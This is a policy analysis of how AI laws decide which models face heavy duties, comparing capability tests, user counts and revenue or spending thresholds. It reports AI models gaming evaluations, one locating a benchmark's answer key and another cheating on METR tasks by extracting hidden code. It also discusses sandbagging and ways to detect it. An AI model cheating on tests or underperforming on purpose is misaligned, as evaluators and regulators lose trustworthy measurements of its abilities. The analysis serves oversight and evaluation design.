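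Most of this evidence concerns how safely models behave, but a screening test measures skill. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which skill benchmark it was facing, found the answer key and used it, which could only have helped its score. So at present, a low screening score is probably more likely to come from poor elicitation than from a model holding back.

If a model did hold back, more testing of the same kind wouldn't reveal it. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an evaluator can't tell from an average score whether a model behaves differently in tests. Suppose half the tasks look like tests and half look like ordinary work. A model that fails all of the first half and solves all of the second averages 50%, and so does a model that solves half of each. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to score the two kinds of task separately, but a standard benchmark contains only one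 kind.

### One model, several scores

Two cases from 2026 show how much a result can change even when nobody is trying to lower it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends on how METR treats the attempts that involved cheating.

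| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | METR gives none |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. If a hypothetical law covered models with a time horizon above 24 hours, METR's usual method would exempt Sol and the other two would cover it. Even the usual method leaves open whether Sol is above the threshold. A threshold set relative to the leading models would be no easier to apply. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the usual method's 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Sol would therefore be exempt if the regulator chose Mythos as its reference model.

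METR's usual method makes sense for research, but in a trigger it would give a developer that wants an exemption less reason to train its model not to cheat, because cheating lowers the score. The fairest legal conclusion would be that Sol has no valid score and should therefore undergo a full evaluation. METR did judge, from other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but a fixed threshold would not allow for that kind of expert judgement.

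The second case involves the harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score for Astra of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had turned on the same two features for Sol, and they raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without any change to the model.

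The score also depends on the reasoning effort the tester chooses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on this setting. The run that scored 17.5% cost about $38,000, compared with about $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%, so a tester couldn't justify the lower-scoring setting as a way to save money.

If a law set its threshold at 80%, Astra would be covered or exempt depending on the harness used to test it. With a relative threshold, a regulator could take Astra's 99.9% as the reference, test an exact copy of Astra with the Standard harness, and find that the copy scored 37 points lower. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press coverage, including its own, made a similar mistake by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

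ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A law concerned with what people can do with a model needs tests that include those features, because customers get them.

### Scores go out of date

Even a sound score describes a model at one time, with one set of tools. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several ways to get more out of a finished model, such as giving it internet access or having several copies criticise one another's work. Customers can use these methods months after the test. The developer can also add new tools or train the model further.

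Suppose Larkspur's model gets an honest score of 30% in March, when the line is 40%. In June, Larkspur gives the model a better way to keep track of long tasks. The model would now score 50%, but nobody retests it. If the EU used this line, Larkspur would have to notify the Commission, but it doesn't know that the model has crossed the line. An update can therefore bring back the circularity that the screening test had resolved.

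A law can deal with this by making an exemption lapse after six months, or sooner if the developer trains the model further or gives it important new tools. Larkspur knows without a test whether any of these has happened. These conditions don't cover what customers do, which Larkspur can't fully predict. But it can test with the strongest tools available and leave a margin for later improvements. The AI Security Institute thinks such tests may also help to forecast future capabilities.

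As with compute, drift matters less when the threshold is set relative to the leading models than when it marks a fixed level of danger, because new tools usually improve the leading models too. But a regulator that uses a relative threshold has to retest its reference models as tools improve, or the threshold will become outdated.

### What helps an honest developer

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest several safeguards to accompany their benchmark score. The most useful one for an honest developer is a test protocol that specifies exactly how to run each benchmark. It prevents accidentally low scores if it covers the settings that matter, and the developer doesn't have to guess how much elicitation is enough.

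They think a detailed protocol leaves little room for weak elicitation in question-and-answer tests, but more in long practical tasks. For those tasks, they would require only a few basic tools, because a screening test has to compare models and needn't find each one's maximum performance. That works if a basic setup holds every model back equally, but the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that it may not. All models used the same Standard harness, but replacing it raised Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by 37. (OpenAI and ARC Prize used different sets of games, so the comparison is rough.) Using the same basic setup for every model can therefore change which ones score highest, and the regulator would have to update the protocol as developers change how their models work.

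A second test by the regulator also helps because it catches mistakes the developer missed. An honest developer's only reason to object is that a higher score may bring it under the law.

### What stops a dishonest one

A protocol is much less useful against a developer that wants a low score. It restricts how the developer runs the test but not which model the developer submits, so the developer could submit a weaker version than the one it sells.

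Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise the score or to lower it. Their hidden test sets can help enforce this. If a developer has made its model fail the published questions, the model should do better on similar questions the developer has never seen. Suppose it gets 48% on 200 public questions and 62% on 200 hidden ones of the same difficulty. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 10 points, so the regulator would have good reason to investigate. But the comparison won't detect this kind of manipulation if the developer has weakened the model across a whole subject, or if the model does worse on anything that looks like a test.

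Statistical tests can also flag suspiciously low scores. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) examines one such test from clinical neuropsychology. Someone who knows none of the answers to 200 four-option questions should get about 50 right by guessing. Fewer than 38 would happen by luck only about 2% of the time, so such a score suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. However, small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The test can also produce false positives, since DeepSeek-R1 scored far below chance on one benchmark by accident. Above all, a developer that wants an exemption only needs its model to score just under the threshold, which is far above chance.

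The regulator's own test is the strongest check, as long as the regulator tests the model that customers get. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator's result take precedence if the regulator gets substantially better performance with the methods the developer claimed to have used. This rule is too narrow, because a developer that openly chose weak methods could keep its low score. It would be better to count the highest valid score, whoever obtained it and by whatever method. An argument by Vishwarupe and colleagues supports this approach. They argue that evidence that a model can do something remains good even if the model behaves differently elsewhere, while a claim about how often it does so becomes weaker.

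Regulators will sometimes need more access to a model than a customer has. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a small exercise in which evaluators couldn't reliably tell deliberately weakened models from ordinary ones, though a little further training restored the weakened models' full performance. The Commission can demand the access needed for such training. Its task is also easier than the evaluators', because a coverage decision depends on what the model can do, and the Commission needn't prove why the model scored badly.

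An evaluator that works by agreement with the developer is in a weaker position than a regulator. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

Whistleblowers make it riskier for a developer to lower a model's score deliberately, because several people will usually know and any of them may report it. They are little help when the low score comes from an honest mistake, or from a model that behaves differently when tested without its developer's knowledge of the change.

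Hobbhahn and colleagues also count on reputation to deter companies from deliberately scoring low, since a low score suggests a poor model. OpenAI's work on its ARC-AGI-3 scores is good evidence that reputation matters to leading companies, at least on benchmarks that customers follow. It matters less near the threshold. If the threshold is 40%, a model that could score 42% needs to lose only three points to fall below it, and few customers would care about the difference. Reputation also gives no protection if a company can show the regulator one score and its customers another, so the law should treat any score a company advertises as evidence when deciding whether its model is covered.

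Concern for reputation may even encourage underperformance on a test of dangerous abilities. A company would be glad to announce that its model is no help in making biological weapons, so a low score on that test could bring it both an exemption and good publicity. If the publicity were worth €1 million to Larkspur, *L* would be −1 instead of 1, and the chance of discovery needed to keep it honest would rise from 20% to 30%. Computer security is a mixed case, because OpenAI advertises Astra's skill in it.

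## Can the number of users serve as the trigger?

A trigger based on reach (the number of people or businesses that use a model) avoids the circularity because a company can count its users without testing its model. It also gives companies no reason to make their models score badly on a test. Reach suits harms that grow with ordinary use, such as bias and misinformation. It is a poor trigger for evaluating dangerous capabilities, because companies usually can't count users until after release and the most dangerous models may have very few users.

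### Harm from ordinary models

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another outside study for the Joint Research Centre, argues that chatbots' influence on what people read and believe becomes a risk to society once a model has enough users. One slanted answer has little effect, but public opinion can shift if millions of people get the same slant. The study's examples include a model that argues against AI regulation when asked about it, one that relies on gender stereotypes in stories, and one that misinforms people about climate change.

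A chatbot can give many people misleading answers without being a frontier model. Suppose a mediocre chatbot gives a misleading answer to one health question in 200, and each user asks one health question a week. It would give five misleading answers a week with 1,000 users and 250,000 with 50 million.

One reason to count users per model rather than per company is that a model's biases influence all its users in the same direction. Fifty chatbots with a million users each might make as many mistakes as one model with 50 million users, but if their biases differ, the effects partly cancel out.

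Röttger and colleagues accept that a large number of users alone doesn't plausibly cause a catastrophe, so the harms from wide use are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities. But people already use these models so widely that these harms are almost certainly happening now, while experts still disagree about how likely catastrophic harms are.

It is less clear that the AI Act's upper-tier duties would help. Röttger and colleagues checked them against the third draft of the Code of Practice, whose main list of systemic risks covered only risks from frontier capabilities. Discrimination and threats to democratic processes appeared in a secondary list of risks to consider. They conclude that most of the duties are general enough to cover bias too, since a provider could report on it along with other risks. That is fair, but the provider of a popular, mediocre chatbot would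 also have to pay for adversarial testing and for protecting the model's weights, which do little to reduce bias.

### What the AI Act's user numbers do

Annex XIII of the Act presumes a high market impact once a provider has made its model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It also counts registered end users but sets no threshold for them.

The presumption based on user numbers is much weaker than the one for training compute. It settles only one of the seven criteria, and the model enters the upper tier only if the Commission then designates it. A provider that passes 10,000 business users doesn't have to notify anyone, because the duty to notify depends on high-impact capabilities.

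It is also somewhat unclear whether reach can be enough without high-impact capabilities. Under Recital 111, a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact on the market due to its reach. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The provider of a popular but mediocre model could argue that the model's harms, however widespread, fall outside that definition. This is a serious argument, because a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. The Commission's best reply is that the Act lets it designate a model for an equivalent "impact" as well as for equivalent capabilities, and the word "impact" would add nothing if every designation also required the capabilities. Röttger and colleagues think the Act allows the Commission to consider reach, which is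 easier to defend than a designation based on reach alone.

The phrase "made available to" is also ambiguous. Suppose Larkspur sells access to its models on a platform where 12,000 European businesses already have accounts, and adds a new model. If "made available" means that customers can use the model, it passes 10,000 on the first day, as Larkspur knew beforehand. If it means that they have actually used the model, the count may take months to get there. The first reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words and lets Larkspur know the number earlier, but it makes the number a worse guide to harm because the new model might have no actual users.

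On either reading, a bakery with three employees counts for as much as a bank with 50,000.

### Who is a "registered" user?

Many people use a model without registering with the company that made it. Suppose Larkspur has released its model's weights and also runs a chatbot, and the model's monthly users in the EU are as follows.

| How people reach the model | Users | Registered with Larkspur? |
|---|---|---|
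| Larkspur's chatbot, with an account | 900,000 | Yes |
| Larkspur's chatbot, without an account | 150,000 | No |
| A language-learning app built on the model | 2,500,000 | No, only the app's maker is |
| Copies that other companies run for their staff | 600,000 | No |

Larkspur has 900,000 registered end users, but more than 4 million people use its model. If the law counted only registered end users, Larkspur could lower its count by letting people chat without an account, which would probably increase the number of people who use the model.

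Röttger and colleagues would instead count everyone who directly interacts with the model, whether by typing into a chatbot or by sending requests from their own software. They would count a person only after more than a certain number of requests in a month. They leave that number open, but want it above one, so that a single try doesn't count, and low enough to include casual users. For people without accounts, they would count internet addresses, which is less accurate because one person may use several.

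Users who reach a model through resellers and apps are harder to count. The language-learning app's maker has one account with Larkspur, so Larkspur counts one customer although the app has 2.5 million users. The study proposes that whoever offers the model to users report how many they have, whether or not that company developed the model. The app's maker would report its 2.5 million, and a cloud company offering an open model would report its own customers. The regulator would add up the reports for each model every month. Some people would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to make little difference.

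They would exempt companies with few users from reporting. They expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of companies to report, and the trigger for the model itself to be in the millions. But nobody knows how many users most models have, so they suggest starting the reports several months before setting either number.

The exemption matters for downloaded models. If the last row of the table consists of 1,200 companies with 500 users each, and the reporting threshold is 1,000 users, none of the companies reports and all 600,000 users go uncounted. The proposal also leaves out people who run a model at home for their own use, which seems reasonable because any one model is unlikely to have millions of them.

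A larger omission is indirect exposure. If a journalist uses a model to write an article that a million people read, the count rises by one. Röttger and colleagues exclude readers because almost every internet user would otherwise count as a user of every major model. They are probably right that including readers would make the count useless. But misinformation often spreads this way, so their count misses part of the harm they want to capture.

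Under this scheme, only the regulator sees all the reports, so Larkspur can't work out its own total and could pass the trigger without knowing. This problem is much milder than the one with capability, because the regulator already has the number and only has to tell Larkspur.

Outsiders can't easily check how many people use a model. Röttger and colleagues reject public substitutes such as download counts, search volume and social media mentions, because these measure popularity and some are easy to inflate. They also reject surveys, since most people don't know which version of a model they are using, and this leaves only the companies' own records.

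Few companies would give up real users to avoid a duty, because doing so is expensive, but dividing users between models is cheaper. A company with 4 million users could put those who pay on one model and everyone else on another, and keep each model under a trigger of 3 million. The Commission's guidelines limit this, because further training by the same provider counts as part of the same model, but two models trained separately would still have separate user counts.

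The study doesn't address whether the AI Act lets the Commission require these reports. The Commission can request information from providers of general-purpose models, but the language-learning app's maker may not be one. A complete count would probably need new legislation.

### How the Digital Services Act counted ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, already uses a user count as a mandatory screening test. Pinsent Masons explains that providers of online search engines must publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months, and that a service with 45 million or more is eligible for the strictest tier of regulation. The Commission then designates the service.

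OpenAI has published these figures for ChatGPT's search function. The first two come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

| Period | Average monthly EU users | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 times |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 times |
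| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 times |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 times |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 times |

OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The Commission designated ChatGPT more than ten months later, on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to elections, minors and users' mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

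OpenAI had declared the number itself, and the delay came from the Commission's analysis of whether ChatGPT counted as a large online search engine. The Commission's spokesman said it had to decide such questions about language models "case-by-case", GDN Online reported. The Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can answer questions by searching the web. A trigger based on user numbers can therefore apply only as quickly as the regulator can decide whether the service fits the legal definition. The next decision about a chatbot with web search should be faster, because the Commission has now settled that point.

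But the published figure covers only the search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that search users are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU, and that the chatbot can answer without searching the web. Someone who asks it for advice about a divorce may not be counted. Whether the new duties extend to such conversations is uncertain. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search.

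Companies seem to have reported honestly even near the 45 million threshold. Roblox, a gaming platform, put its average at 46.6 million users, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. An estimate 4% lower would have kept it out of the top tier. But one case is weak evidence, because a company that lowered its estimate to just under 45 million would look like any other company below the threshold.

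The six-month average also makes the trigger late for a service that is growing quickly. If a new chatbot grows steadily from nothing to 90 million users in six months, its average is only 45 million, so it already has twice the threshold when it qualifies. It then has several more months to comply. The monthly reports that Röttger and colleagues propose would catch it sooner. The average is more stable, however, and the Commission can revoke a designation only after a service has stayed below the threshold for a whole year, so a company doesn't move in and out of the tier whenever usage dips briefly.

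### China's lower numbers

In China, reaching a set number of users is enough to trigger a safety assessment for some AI services. The country's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. They exclude customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools that don't do this. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the final rules require a provider to carry out a safety assessment and report to the provincial internet regulator when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

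A service qualifies if it meets either threshold, so a million accounts are enough even if few are active, and a service with fewer accounts qualifies if enough people use it each month. The monthly threshold is 1/450 of the one in the EU's Digital Services Act. The lower number makes sense for services that may foster dependence in each user, because they can do harm without a mass audience.

The user count is only one of several triggers, and usually not the first to apply. A provider must also do an assessment when it launches such a service, when new technology changes the service significantly, or when there is a risk to national security or the public interest. The regulator can also order one. So a companion app with 500 users should already have an assessment on file, and it must do another when it passes 100,000 users.

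The second assessment can cover things that the first could not. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the final text lists the number of users, their ages, how long they spend on the service, and how the provider handles complaints and users in crisis. A provider can only guess at most of this before launch, so for this kind of assessment it is partly an advantage that the trigger comes after release.

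App stores must check that a service has done its assessment before they list it, an independent check that the AI Act lacks. The fines are small, at about $1,500 to $15,000 in serious cases and up to $30,000 if the breach harms someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins. The threat of suspension probably matters more. According to Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, the operators of several leading Chinese AI apps announced that they would close their agent services on 15 July, and some moved these services to separate apps. A separate app lets them handle compliance in one place, and may also lower the user count if the regulator counts only the people who follow the service there.

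These assessments don't measure how capable the underlying model is, so the Chinese rule is a precedent for using the number of users to trigger duties that address emotional harm, not dangerous capabilities.

### Powerful models with few users

The main objection to using the number of users as the trigger is that it comes too late. A full evaluation is most useful before release, when the developer can still fix the model or hold it back, but a new company has no users at that point. An established company that plans to replace the model inside a chatbot with 100 million users, however, knows roughly how many people will use the new one. A law could therefore require any company that puts a new model into an existing product to forecast its number of users. This would solve the timing problem for the largest chatbots, but not for a new company that grows unexpectedly.

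A trigger based on user numbers wouldn't help with a capable model that its developer keeps from the public. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected and vetted partners. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Anthropic did this to reduce the risk of misuse and give defenders time to prepare. Hardly any user threshold would cover a model released this way. If other developers do the same, the models that worry them most will have the fewest users, and the trigger will tend to exempt the models that most need a full evaluation.

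Restricting access does reduce the risk that a user will attempt a serious attack. If one user in a million would attempt one, 50 million users include about 50 such people, while 200 vetted partners almost certainly include none. A trigger based on the number of users would reward the developer for this precaution. But somebody could steal the model, or a partner could give it more access to computer systems than is safe, and neither risk depends on having many customers. The developer also needs to know what the model can do before it can judge whether vetting is enough.

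The gap is even clearer for models that a laboratory uses only internally. Annex XIII's business count doesn't cover a model that the provider hasn't offered to other businesses. Latham & Watkins think that internal use probably falls outside the Chinese rules too, since those cover services for the public. The study's definition does include employees, but a laboratory with 5,000 staff would still be far below a trigger in the millions. If one employee runs a thousand copies of the model on a research project, that still counts as one user. Training compute doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone outside the company uses the model.

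### Harms for which reach is the right trigger

The number of users works best as a trigger when a harm comes from ordinary use and adds up across many people. Examples include political slant, stereotypes, everyday misinformation and a chatbot's effect on which news sites people visit. Testing a model can show that it has a slant, but not how many people the slant affects.

The duties should then fit those harms. The Digital Services Act's requirements fit better than the AI Act's full evaluation because they include outside audits and data access for researchers. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe how AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using that access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers will be able to make similar requests about ChatGPT. This kind of work needs real users, so little is lost by waiting until a service has them.

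A user-count trigger works less well for emotional dependence and harm to children. These harms come from ordinary use, but a companion app with 5,000 vulnerable teenagers can do severe damage long before it reaches any threshold. Providers of such services should have to assess them at launch, as in China, and again when the number of users reaches a set level.

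## Can revenue or spending serve as the trigger?

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that base a developer's heaviest duties partly on its revenue. Revenue and spending triggers avoid the circularity because a company knows what it earned and spent without testing any model. But a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Revenue is a worse guide than spending, because a company has to spend money to build a strong model but can build one before it has earned anything.

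### How three states set coverage

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, starts from training compute. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a library of AI laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. (An affiliate is a company or person that controls the developer, is under its control, or has the same controlling owner.)

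| Duties of every frontier developer | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses | Write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish summaries of each new model's risk assessments and their results |
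| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use |
| Don't retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers | Give those staff an anonymous internal channel for reports |

The duties that involve testing are all in the right-hand column. A large developer's framework must describe how it sets capability thresholds and assesses whether its models pass them. Compute and revenue therefore determine whether a developer has to do anything about a model, and capability then affects what it has to do. A developer with revenue below $500 million doesn't have to assess its model. The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers.

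New York first used spending as part of its trigger. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one that took 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Its duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The act priced the final training run at average American cloud rates, so a company that owned its chips couldn't claim a lower cost.

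That $100 million floor would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. At 40% utilisation, Nvidia's H100 chips need about 69 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $139 million, which is above the floor, but at $1.40 it costs $97 million and the model would be exempt.

The act also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. But a company that had only distilled one model for $6 million would have had no duties, because it would still have been far below the $100 million total. The clause mattered for companies already above that total, which would have had duties for their small distilled models as well as their large ones.

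The governor signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) drops the cost floor and the distillation clause and adopts California's two tiers, with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. It also cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

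Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two thresholds but also requires large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and the act's other transparency rules. An earlier version of the bill applied the main fines only to large developers, as in California.

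Congress may replace all of this. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) presents a federal proposal, released on 4 June for comment before its sponsors introduce a bill, so its thresholds may change. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would impose a three-year freeze on state laws about how AI systems are built, and place binding requirements on large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft has a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers too. A company below that threshold would escape even the light duties that the states base on compute alone.

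California's definitions may change too. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review all three by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those are sensible standards, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. The legislature removed that power in response to opposition, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

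### Last year's accounts

Revenue is easy to know in advance and to check from outside. By January, a company knows roughly what it earned the previous year, whatever its models can do. Independent auditors check the accounts of listed companies, and large private companies are often audited too because investors and lenders want it.

SB 53 doesn't define "gross revenues" or require audited figures. Suppose customers pay $600 million for Larkspur's models through a cloud company, which keeps $120 million and passes on the rest. If Larkspur is the seller, its gross revenue is $600 million. If the cloud company is the seller and pays Larkspur a royalty, Larkspur's gross revenue is $480 million, which is below the $500 million threshold. A company just above the threshold could also get under it by delaying a few contracts from December to January, though a growing company could do this only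 once or twice. Both problems affect only companies near the threshold.

A large company would also find it hard to ignore the law unnoticed. Suppose again that coverage costs $5 million, and take California's maximum fine for a single violation, $1 million. A company that gets caught pays both, so ignoring the law saves money only if the chance of discovery is below 5/6, or about 83%. For a capability trigger, that fine would be far too small. For a revenue trigger it may be enough, because everyone knows which AI companies are large. New York will even publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required disclosure statement, and a famous name missing from it would stand out. (A company could still deny that its model passed 10^26 operations, which is harder to check.)

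The worst weakness of a trigger based on the previous year's accounts is the delay. If a start-up releases its first model in February 2027 and earns $900 million by December, it becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028. For almost eleven months, it can sell a leading model without publishing a risk assessment.

### The case for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), make the fullest argument for a trigger based on the company rather than the model. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Counting planned spending avoids the delay that affects revenue. They would also consider other amounts, or counting only spending on compute.

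Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that nobody yet knows which properties of a model are dangerous or how to measure them, and that the main task of frontier regulation is to help the public and government find out. It would therefore be unwise to make a law's coverage depend on the answer. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would also give developers what they call perverse incentives to avoid investigating their models. Larkspur has exactly this incentive.

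They think compute thresholds avoid this problem but increasingly miss small, capable models such as OpenAI's o1-mini. They also point out that some risks don't come from any single model. A spy may steal a valuable training method, or a disloyal employee may sabotage a safety system. A company may also combine a capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology with a weaker model that has it, creating a risk that neither model poses alone.

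Regulators approve drugs one at a time, since a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because of something its maker does next. But much of banking law applies to the bank itself, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A company-wide rule would also end the argument about when a modified model counts as a new one, since the developer could report on all its models at regular intervals.

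These are good reasons to regulate how a developer runs its business, but they don't all support using size as the trigger. As Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, a law could apply company-wide duties to any developer that has trained one model above a compute threshold. The arguments specific to a spending trigger are that it is simple, spares small companies and needs fewer updates. The last point is doubtful because training runs keep growing, and spending rises with them unless chips become cheaper at the same rate. A $1 billion threshold that covers a handful of companies now would probably cover many more within a few years.

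Spending is also harder to check than revenue. The sample rule counts work whose "express or foreseeable aim" is a model with broad, roughly human abilities. That doesn't bring back the circularity, because a company knows its aims without testing anything. But published accounts don't separate this work from the rest. Suppose Larkspur spends $1.5 billion on chips that it uses both for research and for serving customers, and it keeps the records of how the chips' time is divided. The law covers Larkspur if research takes 70% of that time, which counts as $1.05 billion of spending, but not if research takes 60%, which counts as $900 million.

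Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that companies will divide their spending among several legal entities. They reply that courts can already look behind such arrangements, for instance with the common-control tests in banking law. They add that bad-faith evasion should be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. This is convincing for deliberate evasion, but the sample rule would be stronger with an affiliate clause like California's. As written, four sister companies that spend $400 million each all fall below the threshold, and somebody would have to go to court to have their spending added together.

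The other objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. The paper concedes that a size trigger would then be inadequate on its own, and that it has no very good answer for the models such a trigger misses. It says the most advanced developers would probably still pose distinctive risks, so a law aimed at them would still be needed. It also suggests investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. But this leaves open who would test a dangerous model from a small company, which is the most important question for a coverage trigger.

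### Companies that don't fit

Under the state laws, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell owes only the light duties, however good its model is. California's legislature anticipated this problem, finding in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. A spending trigger covers such a laboratory as soon as it spends enough.

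Revenue is an even worse guide for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that gives its model away may earn very little from it, even if millions of people use it. Revenue works better when the developer has another business, because the state laws count all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from AI. An advertising group that releases its model for free therefore still counts as a large developer.

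A rich company that adapts someone else's open-weight model probably doesn't become a large frontier developer in California or New York, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required computing power. For example, a bank with $5 billion in revenue might fine-tune a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, but the bank itself would use only a tiny fraction of the required computing power.

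New York's law formally covers developers abroad. It applies to any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and its revenue threshold isn't limited to American sales. But reliable accounts are hard to get from a private company in another country, especially one with no American office. The law also limits its definition of a "person" to nongovernmental organisations, so a laboratory that belongs directly to a foreign government probably falls outside it.

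Affiliate rules deal well with the most obvious kind of spin-off. If a company with $3 billion in revenue moves its AI laboratory into a subsidiary that sells nothing, the parent's revenue still counts. The rules are less clear about a cloud company that owns 40% of a laboratory and supplies all its chips. The cloud company's revenue counts if it controls the laboratory, but SB 53 doesn't define control. New York requires privately held large developers to list everyone who owns 5% or more, which would help a regulator decide who controls a laboratory, but only companies that already accept that they are large have to file the list.

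The duties attached to a frontier model can lapse when it is sold. If a developer sells the model, but not the company itself, to an unrelated buyer with $2 billion in revenue, the buyer isn't a frontier developer under New York's amended law because the buyer hasn't trained the model. The original act transferred the duties to whoever bought the full rights. The amendments removed that clause, and it would be worth restoring.

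Finally, a large company may have a harmless model or none. The states' compute condition exempts supermarkets and airlines, however much they earn. A spending trigger alone also exempts them, but it covers a company that has spent $1 billion on a model that performs poorly. That mistake is tolerable because a $5 million evaluation would add 0.5% to that spending.

### A rich company and a poor one

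Suppose Foxglove is a grocery and cloud computing group with revenue of $40 billion. Last year it spent $1.2 billion on AI research and trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The model is mediocre, and people use it mostly to plan meals. Teasel is a laboratory with 60 employees, revenue of $30 million and a lot of investors' money. It spent $350 million on AI research last year, and its model, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, is among the best in the world at breaking into computer networks.

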